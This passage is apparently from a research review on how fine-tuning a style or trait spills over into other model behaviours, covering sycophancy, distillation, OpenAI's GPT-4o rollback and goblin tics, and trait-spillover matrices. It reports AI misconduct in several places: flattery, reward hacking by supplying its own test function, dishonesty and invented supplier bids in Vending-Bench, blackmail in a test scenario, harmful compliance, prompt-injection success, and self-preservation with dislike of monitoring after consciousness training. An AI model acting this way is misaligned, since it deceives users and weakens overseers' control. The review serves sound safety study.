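Zehr and co-authors also extracted an internal direction associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from supervised fine-tuning. Persona-related data tended to score highly, as did text with words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while dry, factual text scored low. The measure is correlational and may reflect cheerfulness as much as agreement. Still, the result suggests that these models represent a friendly manner and sycophancy in overlapping ways, as the politeness explanation of the warmth results predicts. The researchers acknowledge that stronger models, themselves trained on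 preferences, wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so some of the sycophancy could have come from those teacher models.

### A harmful teacher can pass on its behaviour through the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student learns from its own writing, which seems like a safeguard against picking up a teacher's misalignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether misalignment still passes to the student in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned a Llama model on harmful answers about medicine or sport, then used it as the teacher to train a fresh copy of the original Llama on harmless prompts. The table gives the share of the student's answers that were misaligned but coherent. For comparison, the rate was 6.7% for the original model and averaged 83.3% for the teachers.

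| Training method | Varied everyday prompts | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

On everyday prompts, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT did. When the researchers removed the student's misaligned answers before each update, discarding 15 to 20% of the text, the final rate of misalignment was about the same. Ye and colleagues found that on-policy training better preserved accuracy on unrelated questions, but this advantage evidently doesn't extend to blocking a teacher's traits.

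In distillation, the teacher model that supplies the probabilities can be different from the model that wrote the text, and Askin and colleagues used this to separate their effects. When a Qwen teacher trained on harmful medical tutoring scored its own text, its students had a misalignment rate of 52.8%. When it scored text from a model trained on harmful sports summaries, the rate was 51.7%. With the sports model as the teacher, the rates were 16.4% and 12.8%. The misalignment rate depended much more on which model scored the text than on which model wrote it, although the choice of prompts also had a large effect, as the mathematics column shows.

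These teachers were harmful most of the time, so a teacher told to "be warm" should have much weaker effects. But the results are another reason to test the teacher with the instruction in its prompt, as well as inspecting the training text. The influence can also be beneficial. When the researchers gave misaligned students a well-behaved teacher, all three methods brought the students back close to the original model's rate.

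### Direct tests of distilling one instruction

No published experiment seems to have distilled a single harmless style instruction into a model that was its own teacher and then measured sycophancy, hedging and refusals. The closest is the pirate experiment, which used almost the same method but tested only ability. Ye and colleagues distilled prompts that specified tasks, not styles.

*Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) describes an attempt to train a disposition into small models using data from several teachers, each contributing a personality trait. Neither SFT nor DPO shifted the disposition without damaging ability. Anyone who runs the missing experiment should therefore first check that training changed the model's style, because otherwise a lack of side effects means little.

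The test should also include runs with the instruction restored. *When Context Returns* reports that restoring the original prompt after distillation can make a student fail questions it answers correctly without the prompt. That study used long, task-specific prompts, so a two-word instruction may be safer. But users will sometimes ask a warm model to be warm, which could cause the same problem in ordinary use. The paper's remedy is to train the student to answer consistently with and without the prompt.

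A first version of the missing experiment would take few resources. Someone could repeat the pirate recipe with "be warm" in place of the pirate instruction, then test the resulting model on Ibrahim and colleagues' questions, with and without a false belief attached.

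## Side effects found in deployed models: GPT-4o, the Nerdy personality and Claude Opus 4.7

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described changes to training that altered a released model in ways they hadn't intended. These models were larger than those in most of the experiments and had a great many users, but the companies changed many things at once and published few numbers. Of these cases, ChatGPT's Nerdy personality comes closest to a single style instruction. The GPT-4o update adjusted the default personality along with much else, and the business training for Claude Opus 4.7 wasn't about style.

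### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, describes the update as meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective. It attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account identifies a specific change, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, and their relative weights shape the final model. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its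 own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward for an answer $y$ is a weighted average of the main reward and any new ones:

$$R(y)=w\,r_{\text{main}}(y)+(1-w)\,r_{\text{new}}(y)$$

The main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while two new rewards each give them 0.5 and 0.9. Adding either new reward alone, with a fifth of the total weight, leaves the main reward's weight $w$ at 0.8, and the candid answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. Adding both, with a fifth each, lowers $w$ to 0.6, and the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

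OpenAI's tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small trial with real users also went well, but the results of such trials depend partly on thumbs-up ratings. The update had trained the model to earn those ratings, so a good result was weak evidence that its answers were better.

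Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. They didn't specifically flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later said this was "the wrong call". Testers noticed the change in style before anyone had measured the sycophancy, which is useful to know for anyone training a style.

OpenAI first edited the system prompt to limit the damage, then restored the previous model over about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and release notes that explain known limitations.

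The GPT-4o case is good evidence that a large company's tests can miss sycophancy, but much weaker evidence that a friendlier style causes it. Users may give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings may have rewarded sycophancy directly. In the warmth study, by contrast, the models became more sycophantic after training on answers meant to be accurate. OpenAI also published no comparison with a model trained without the new reward, so its explanation remains what it called an "early assessment".

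### Goblins from the Nerdy personality

After the rollback, OpenAI promised users a choice of personalities. ChatGPT later offered one called Nerdy, whose system prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who undercuts pretension with playful language. OpenAI also rewarded the model for this style during training, which produced the goblin metaphors.

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include the word in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

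Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced them to the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

Some of that gap comes from the prompt, which asks for playful language. To find out whether training had widened it, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI didn't report how strong this preference was.

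OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as goblin mentions rose with the prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the share of answers with a goblin rose from 1% to 5% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.05% without it, both would have grown fivefold, but the first would have risen by 4 percentage points and the second by 0.04. The habit could therefore spread beyond Nerdy while most goblins still appeared in Nerdy responses.

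Later training probably spread the goblin habit further. OpenAI reuses some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for SFT. If a reward makes goblins more common in those answers, the next round of SFT teaches the model to mention them, and it writes more goblin answers that could be reused. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

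OpenAI's account doesn't specify whether the reused answers kept the Nerdy prompt. If they didn't, this stage would have worked much like context distillation.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used creature words less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then added an instruction to the Codex prompt not to use them. Retiring a personality evidently doesn't undo the effects its training has already had on later models and datasets.

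OpenAI measured a spillover in vocabulary but published no results on whether the Nerdy training also changed accuracy, agreement with users or refusals. Extra mentions of goblins are an unusually easy side effect to find, because a program can count a rare word. If the reward had also made the model slightly more willing to agree with people, a word count would not have revealed it. The reward could equally have made the model more honest, since the Nerdy prompt asked for enthusiasm about truth and critical thinking.

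### When a trained habit stays with its prompt

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why some habits spread beyond the prompt they were trained with. It suggests that a language model has a default persona, the assistant that answers when no system prompt asks for anything else, and that this persona also influences how the model behaves under other prompts. Under this model, if a training prompt brings out a character close to the default, training changes the default persona and the new habit spreads, but if the prompt brings out a very different character, the habit mostly stays with that character.

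The researchers measure how closely a habit stays with its training prompt by its narrowness:

$$\Delta=B(s)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}B(s_k)$$

Here $B(s)$ is how often the behaviour appears with the training prompt $s$, and the second term is its average rate under $K$ other prompts. If a model mentions goblins in 60% of its answers with the training prompt and in 10% on average with the others, the narrowness is 50 percentage points.

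Researchers trained 120 versions of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 system prompts for each of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, being sycophantic about mathematics, and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's average hidden state from its usual position. The further a prompt moved it, the narrower the trained behaviour tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

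The system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" is close to the default, and habits trained with it spread widely. When Llama was trained with this prompt to mention goblins, it did so in 60% of its answers with the prompt and 51% under other prompts. The researchers also replaced parts of the trained models' hidden states with those of the original models. Narrow habits depended more on the hidden states at the system prompt, while broad habits depended more on the hidden states at the tokens that open every assistant turn under any prompt.

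A model's training history matters too. In one experiment, the researchers trained a behaviour with no system prompt, with one particular system prompt, or first without that prompt and then with it. The table shows how often the behaviour then appeared, averaged over three training prompts.

| Behaviour | How they trained it | With the training prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | With the prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
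| Goblins | No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Goblins | No system prompt, then with the prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |
| Sycophancy | With the prompt only | 67.1% | 46.1% |
| Sycophancy | No system prompt | 60.5% | 52.3% |
| Sycophancy | No system prompt, then with the prompt | 77.5% | 70.8% |

A model whose goblin training always used a system prompt almost never mentioned goblins without that prompt. When the model had first been trained to mention goblins without a system prompt, the same training left it mentioning them everywhere, at a rate of 68.0% under prompts the second stage hadn't used. Much of that was left over from the first stage, which alone gave 46.4%. But the second stage added about 22 points, whereas the same training on a fresh model had almost no effect under such prompts.

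This is a plausible explanation for OpenAI's goblins. Zhao, Wu and colleagues also used the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt as a training prompt, and in a fresh model the goblins appeared mostly when that prompt was present, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. OpenAI's models go through several rounds of training, and some of the later examples contained goblins, so the habit had more chances to spread to the default persona. The explanation remains untested on models of that size, and OpenAI trained with a reward, whereas the researchers trained on example answers.

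The two cases may also be more alike than they seem. According to OpenAI's figures, mentions of goblins were still heavily concentrated in Nerdy responses. A habit that appears in a fraction of a percent of other answers looks well contained in an experiment, but when hundreds of millions of people use the model, it will appear often enough for them to notice.

Sycophancy is a greater concern because it spread widely even without the earlier training. The training data consisted of 1,000 accurate answers that praised users for correctly working out the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The trained models then confirmed wrong solutions 46% of the time under other prompts. This can't be attributed to praise alone, because the users in the data were always right and the models could have learned simply to say yes. The models may also have confirmed some wrong solutions before training.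 Still, a dataset of warm answers might contain this kind of praise for users who are right.

To test the explanation more directly, the researchers trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under the Nerdy sentence as it would with no system prompt. This brought the two personas closer together without teaching any of the target behaviours. When they then trained sycophancy under the Nerdy sentence, its narrowness was 5.6 points instead of 26.0, which fits the explanation. The narrowness of the goblin behaviour fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. A comparison run that matched two unrelated personas also reduced the narrowness of sycophancy, to 16.9, so any extra training seems to account for part of the effect.

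### Confining a style, or making it the default

Zhao, Wu and colleagues also propose a way to stop a habit from spreading. While the model learns the behaviour under one prompt, a penalty keeps its answers without a system prompt close to those of the original model:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

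The first term trains the behaviour, and the second is a penalty equal to the average KL divergence between the original model $p_0$ and the model in training $p_\theta$, both run without a system prompt. When Llama was trained to mention goblins under a system prompt calling it "a helpful assistant", the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.0%. Adding answers that the original model had written without a system prompt to the training data worked about as well.

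A similar penalty worked in reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, Qwen learned to cheat on programming problems by supplying its own test function, and did so in 42 to 55% of its answers, depending on the prompt. With it, Qwen cheated in at most 0.2% of its answers under each of the four prompts tested, and kept most or all of its accuracy gains.

This method would suit an optional personality such as Nerdy, but not a model that is meant to be warm by default, because the penalty discourages any change in how the model answers without a prompt, including the warmth. Context distillation deliberately changes those answers, so if the researchers are right, the side effects of a distilled style should appear under most system prompts.

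Adding a corrective prompt after training, as OpenAI did in Codex, may not fully remove such side effects. In a separate test, the researchers trained Qwen, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. When a system prompt then told it to refuse them, it still accepted 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none. That training was much more extreme than a change of tone.

The main uncertainty is how far any of this applies outside fixed system prompts. A user can establish a character gradually over a conversation, and the researchers didn't test that. The distance measure can rank training prompts by how far a habit is likely to spread, but the researchers caution that it can't predict the amount of spread.

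### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents (other AI agents that try to take advantage of it). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, reports that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8.

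The downside appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, finding suppliers and negotiating with them by email. The table shows the model's final balance at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

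Anthropic attributes the fall to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour seen in earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than those models did.

Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. In coding tasks, single attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.3% against Opus 4.7 when the models reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards. When the models operated a computer through its screen, the rates were 7.1% and 0.5%. Dropping the training against adversarial agents could have contributed, but Anthropic doesn't make that connection. Opus 4.8 also raised fewer false alarms about harmless text, which may have made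 it less suspicious of real attacks.

Opus 4.8 did much better than Opus 4.7 on some of Anthropic's honesty tests. When asked to summarise flawed programming work, Opus 4.8 failed to mention important problems only 3.7% of the time, several times less often than Opus 4.7. In another test, Opus 4.7 gave wrong answers 25% of the time because it hadn't traced the code carefully, and Opus 4.8 never did. Anthropic changed other parts of the training as well, so these results don't show how much the removal helped.

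This training was meant to make Opus 4.7 better at business, not to change its style. A negotiator can profit from lying, so the training may have rewarded dishonesty directly. An instruction to sound warm or confident doesn't create the same incentive, unless a judge or user rewards the model for agreeing. The case therefore can't show that changing a model's style makes it dishonest, but it does show that a developer may be unable to remove a side effect without losing some of the ability the training was meant to provide. OpenAI had an easier choice with the goblins, because it could filter them out without making its models less useful.

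Later Claude models again combined business success with dishonesty. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, tested in June, as a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids and set a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version of the simulation. After Opus 4.8, Anthropic had said it was working on training to improve business skills while keeping the model ethical. It is unclear what business training these later models received, but their results suggest the two goals are still hard to combine.

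## Twenty-four traits measured against each other

OpenAI found the goblins because users complained and a researcher thought to search for the word. Finding a side effect that nobody suspects takes a broader search, like the one Hunter and colleagues published in October 2026. They increased one trait at a time in a model, then scored the model on that trait and 23 others, including agreeableness, certainty, sycophancy, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests.

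The researchers raised traits in four ways: a system prompt that asked for the trait, eight example exchanges in the prompt, SFT on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. The models were Qwen3.5-9B (a small chat model), Qwen3.5-9B-Base (the version before assistant training), and Nemotron-3-Super-120B (a much larger chat model). They used SFT and reinforcement learning on all three models and each prompting method on two. The SFT runs were tiny. With eight examples per update, the Qwen models went through their 50 answers once, in six or seven updates. Nemotron needed three passes because one had no measurable effect.

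Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the example answers. An answer written to sound confident may also sound cold, and a model trained on it can then learn both traits. To limit this, the researchers scored every example answer on every other trait, then removed or rewrote questions whose answers differed on more than one unintended trait. They concede that the data still never isolate a single trait, because ordinary language carries hints about many behaviours.

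### From judge scores to one cell

A judge model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored each answer from 0 to 100. A rise from 1 to 5 on such a scale can matter more than a rise from 50 to 54, so Hunter and colleagues converted the scores to log-odds and put all the traits on a common scale, which they call logit-z. In outline, the spillover from a trained trait $A$ to a measured trait $B$, in model $M$ and with method $E$, is

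$$S_{M,E}(A\to B)=\frac{\bar\ell_B(M_{A,E})-\bar\ell_B(M)}{\sigma_B},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{s}{100-s}$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score for trait $B$, and $\ell$ is the log-odds of that score. The average log-odds is $\bar\ell_B(M)$ for the original model and $\bar\ell_B(M_{A,E})$ after raising trait $A$. The standard deviation $\sigma_B$ measures how widely scores for $B$ vary.

Suppose a model's answers to harmful requests all score 10 for compliance before it is trained to be cooperative, and 30 afterwards. The log-odds rise from ln(10/90) = −2.20 to ln(30/70) = −0.85, a change of 1.35. If the standard deviation is 1.6, the spillover from cooperation to compliance is 1.35/1.6 = 0.84. With the same spillover, a model that started at 50 would rise to about 79, so a given spillover doesn't correspond to a fixed number of points.

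When $A$ and $B$ are the same trait, the formula gives the intended effect. The other 23 values for each training run are spillover.

### How far the changes spread

In the typical run, the other traits moved by about a quarter as much as the intended one (a median ratio of 0.27). If training raised agreeableness by 2 units, the others would move by about 0.5 on average, some up and some down. The average side effect was smaller than the intended effect in all but 3 of 237 successful runs. Larger intended effects tended to come with larger side effects, so a developer who chooses a milder style can probably expect milder side effects.

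Training on some harmless traits raised harmful ones in all three models. SFT on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, and SFT on claims of sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. Training on harmless traits raised self-preservation more often than any other harmful trait.

The cooperation result is odd because the same training lowered agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52 each and raised punitiveness by 0.62, which doesn't look like eagerness to please. The compliance test consists of requests for help harming, sabotaging or retaliating against a particular person or group, so a punitive model might be more willing to comply. Much of the effect may also have nothing to do with cooperation, as the comparison with drift below suggests.

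### Certainty, agreeableness and caring about the user

Certainty is the trait closest to a style instruction, since it is nearly the same as "sound confident". SFT on certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2 on average, twice the effect of claimed sentience on self-preservation. A forecast based on human personality research had predicted almost no change in agreeableness.

Part of this may be one behaviour that the judge scored under two headings. The certainty scale measures how firmly a model states and defends its positions, and a model that defends its positions will contradict people more often, which a judge could fairly call disagreeable. The result suggests that a confident style makes a model less accommodating. That would help when the user is wrong and do harm when the model is wrong, but the agreeableness score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

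Agreeableness and caring about the user are the traits closest to warmth. SFT raised them enough for the researchers to count the run as successful in the base model, but it raised neither trait enough in Qwen3.5-9B or Nemotron. System prompts and reinforcement learning raised both traits in every model they were tried on. Chat models probably score high on these traits already, so 50 examples can add little. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about SFT for warmth in a chat model. Ibrahim and colleagues used about 70 times as many responses.

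A factor analysis by Hunter and colleagues gives mild evidence against a link between warmth and sycophancy. The analysis looked for groups of traits that rise and fall together across many runs. Agreeableness grouped with caring about the user, while sycophancy grouped with narcissism, claims of superintelligence and appetite for risk. If warmth and sycophancy were two sides of one trait, they should have landed in the same group. The evidence is only mild because few of the runs were about warmth, and because the analysis lists each trait under its strongest group, so sycophancy may still have a weaker tie to the group containing agreeableness.

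A second matrix contains more traits that are really styles. *Side Effects of Character Training* compares 11 versions of a small Qwen model that Maiya and colleagues had trained as different characters, including sarcastic, humorous and poetic ones. Models judged one another's answers to dilemmas about AI behaviour. The sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original for misalignment, which on this scale means a score about 2.2 times as high. A model deliberately trained to be misaligned scored 115 points above the original. Telling the original model to be sarcastic had no such effect. Training on any character except "goodness", even "loving", lowered the score for goodness.

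The judges may explain much of the sarcasm result. In one of the paper's examples, a scenario invites the model to hide its growing control over a city's traffic signals, and the sarcastic model replies with mock enthusiasm about becoming "an autonomous traffic dictator". Most people would read that as an objection, but the judges may have taken it literally. J. Hunter's first judge made a similar mistake with swearing, and the judges here included small models that had been trained to have unusual characters. So the matrix doesn't overturn Maiya and colleagues' view that character training changes manner more than content, though it is a reason to check sarcastic models by hand.

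### Drift and the "nothing in particular" control

Much of the spillover appeared whatever trait the researchers trained. They estimated this drift in two ways. One was to train three copies of each model on data built like the rest but designed to bring out "nothing in particular". The other was to average the effects of training all the other traits:

$$\hat S_{M,E}(A\to B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{A'\neq A,\;A'\neq B} S_{M,E}(A'\to B)$$

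For example, this formula predicts how cooperation training affects compliance by averaging the effects on compliance of training other traits, such as certainty, narcissism and risk affinity. It uses no information about cooperation itself. The table gives both estimates for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Measured trait | Average over other traits | "Nothing in particular" |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
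| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

The two columns agree in sign but differ in size by a factor of three to five. The average probably overstates the effect of a harmless style, since some of the other traits are unpleasant. Training for spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2. The neutral data may understate the effect, because bland answers are close to what a chat model already writes, so it learns little from them. For most style-only fine-tunes, the true drift probably lies between the two columns.

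Drift may account for part of the cooperation result. Cooperation training raised compliance by 0.84 on average, but if other kinds of training raise it by 0.56, perhaps only 0.3 of that rise is due to cooperation. Measured against the neutral control, the part due to cooperation would be about 0.7. These figures are rough, since 0.84 is an average over models and the drift figures are for Qwen3.5-9B alone. The loss of care for the user looks even less remarkable, because cooperation training lowered care by 0.52 on average and Qwen's drift lowered it by nearly twice that. This drift may also have worked against the attempt to train Qwen to care more.

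Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base and chat versions. Some of that could come from a general pull towards the middle of each scale, but the correlation was still 0.72 after the researchers allowed for this. The neutral fine-tunes also drifted towards the base model, with a correlation of 0.43. Almost any small fine-tune may partly undo the character that a company trained into its assistant.

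Other work supports the idea of a common direction. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues measured how 24 fine-tunes each shifted the hidden states of a small Qwen base model. Every pair of shifts pointed in partly the same direction, even when the two traits produced opposite behaviour. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked four models along seven internal directions, such as honesty, confidence and sycophancy. A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation between fine-tunes, and it ran towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking.

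In two of the four models, training on school mathematics moved the model in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Distance along the axis predicts harm imperfectly. Two fine-tunes of Llama moved equally far along it, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Nghiem and colleagues could tell such cases apart only by using all seven directions.

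Training does not always cause drift. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that small and medium amounts of training on mathematics problems shifted a Llama model's scores for narcissism and other dark traits only modestly, mostly within the margin of error. Training with a penalty for moving away from the original model produced virtually no measurable shift at any amount, and its advantage over other methods was clearest at the larger amounts. Mathematics is a mild test, though, as it was in the refusal experiments.

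### The model that writes the training answers

Hunter and colleagues tested how much it matters which model writes a neutral dataset by training three copies of Llama-3.1-8B on answers to questions that targeted no trait. GPT-4.1-mini, Nemotron and Qwen3-8B each wrote the answers for one copy, with no instructions about character. The researchers then checked whether each copy had moved towards its teacher, the model that wrote its answers, by gaining in traits where the teacher scored higher than the original Llama and losing in traits where the teacher scored lower.

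The correlation between the teacher's difference from Llama and the student's change was 0.90 for Qwen and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini. For Nemotron it was 0.38, no better than chance. So two of the three students recognisably picked up some of their teacher's character from answers that nobody had designed to show it. In the main experiment, Claude wrote nearly all the SFT data, so some of the apparent drift may be movement towards Claude. That is unlikely to explain the rise in compliance with harmful requests or the fall in care for the user. Those changes fit a return to the base model better.

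*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy) gives a more vivid case with the same Qwen base model. Gemma 3 tends to express despair when users keep telling it that it is wrong. Conmy had it answer 20,000 ordinary prompts, removed every exchange with any sign of negative emotion, and trained the Qwen model on the rest. Under pressure, this student expressed more negative emotion than one trained on Llama's answers, but much less than Gemma. Stricter filtering, which removed twice as many examples, barely reduced the effect. Because Gemma and Qwen come from different families, subliminal learning through shared weights is unlikely to explain it.

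A newer Gemma model nearly always blackmails in a well-known test scenario. Training Nemotron on this Gemma model's everyday answers raised Nemotron's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. The Qwen base model, given the same training, almost never blackmailed. Deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role play made no difference, but having another model rewrite the answers to those prompts cut Nemotron's rate to 8.7%. This suggests that a developer who finds an inherited trait may do better to rewrite the relevant answers than to delete them. Conmy used a high learning rate, which may have made the transfer stronger than in ordinary use.

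*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained students on different teachers' answers to identical prompts. The students scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on a test of learning from supplied documents, and the strongest teacher produced the weakest student. Students also reasoned at about the same length as their teachers. These results strengthen the case for using the same teacher for a styled model and its control, ideally the student model itself.

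### Which predictions came true

Hunter and colleagues used rank correlation to compare several ways of predicting SFT spillover. The correlation is 1 if a prediction puts the values in exactly the right order and 0 if it is unrelated to that order.

| Source of the prediction | Rank correlation with SFT spillover |
|---|---|
| The same SFT on the other models | 0.71 |
| Drift (average effect of training other traits) | 0.58 |
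| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| The "nothing in particular" fine-tune | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect (from $B$ to $A$) | 0.18 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for. The best predictor accounts for about half of the variation in rank, and Claude's forecasts account for about an eighth. Claude did worse than the drift formula, which doesn't use the trained trait, even though Claude could read the test questions, the prompts and the judge's instructions.

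Part of the agreement between models behind the 0.71 figure is likely to be shared drift. If every fine-tune makes every model more compliant, one model's results will predict another's even though the change has nothing to do with the trait. All the models also learned from the same Claude-written answers, so any accidental coldness or bluntness in the certainty data would have affected all of them.

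Research on personas in prompts suggests that shared training data matter a great deal. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how models' answers shift when a prompt changes one fact about a persona, such as its tolerance for risk, and how each company's training had altered those shifts. Once they had allowed for differences in overall strength, a pattern learned from one model added almost nothing to predictions for another. Those models had mostly gone through different training, whereas Hunter and colleagues trained theirs the same way. A developer can therefore expect to learn something from a trial on a cheaper model with the same dataset, but much less from published results on a different dataset.

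The system prompt's 0.58 is the most useful number in the table for someone who hasn't yet decided to fine-tune, because a prompt requires no training. But a prompt is far from a sure guide to what training will do, since the warmth prompt and warmth training moved Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions in opposite directions.

Spillover also depends on the training method, since raising the same trait by SFT and by reinforcement learning changed the other traits in different patterns. With reinforcement learning, the effect of trait $B$ on trait $A$ predicted the effect of $A$ on $B$ fairly well, at 0.56, but with SFT it barely predicted it. Training a model to seek power and checking whether its style changes therefore can't show whether the style raises power-seeking.

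### How the persona explanation fares

If a model learns what sort of character would give the training answers, its traits should change together roughly as they occur together in people, at least as human writing describes people. Some of the results fit this prediction. The three groups of traits from the factor analysis were almost the same in all three models and accounted for about half of the variation. One group combined honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics, which sounds like a recognisable kind of person. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, close to the drop of 0.60 forecast from human psychology.

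Training for narcissism should have lowered honesty and humility by the same 0.60, but it lowered them by only 0.08. A correlation between two human traits has no direction, so it can't predict that one trait will affect the other but not vice versa. The persona explanation can allow for this asymmetry, because evidence of humility could count strongly against narcissism without evidence of narcissism counting strongly against humility. But it then needs an independent account of how strongly evidence of one trait counts against another, and nobody has supplied one.

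The Persona Selection Model has more trouble explaining the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. If both methods make a model more agreeable, it isn't obvious why they should imply different characters. One answer is that they supply different evidence, because the model learns from Claude's prose in SFT and from its own in reinforcement learning. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the theory is "directionally correct" but leaves much of the spillover unexplained, which seems fair. Telling Claude to forecast by reasoning about personas didn't give the best predictions either, though this tests Claude's reasoning as much as the theory.

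The persona explanation could account for a result in *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, where a large Qwen model trained on answers from Claude Sonnet 4 introduces itself as Claude, made by Anthropic. The post suggests that the model had seen plenty of Claude's writing in pre-training and learned which name goes with it. Conmy's student might likewise have become gloomy because it identified itself as Gemma. Conmy tested this by training a new student without the answers that mentioned Gemma or Google. The new student no longer identified itself as Gemma but was just as gloomy. This shows a limit of the persona explanation, since a trait can evidently spread without the name that goes with it.

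### Claims of consciousness and feeling

The link between claimed sentience and self-preservation has a close precedent. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua, Betley, Marks and Evans fine-tuned models on text in which the models claim to be conscious. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), the trained models expressed dislike of having their reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down, and a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy. They also claimed to deserve moral consideration. None of these views appeared explicitly in the training data. The models remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models.

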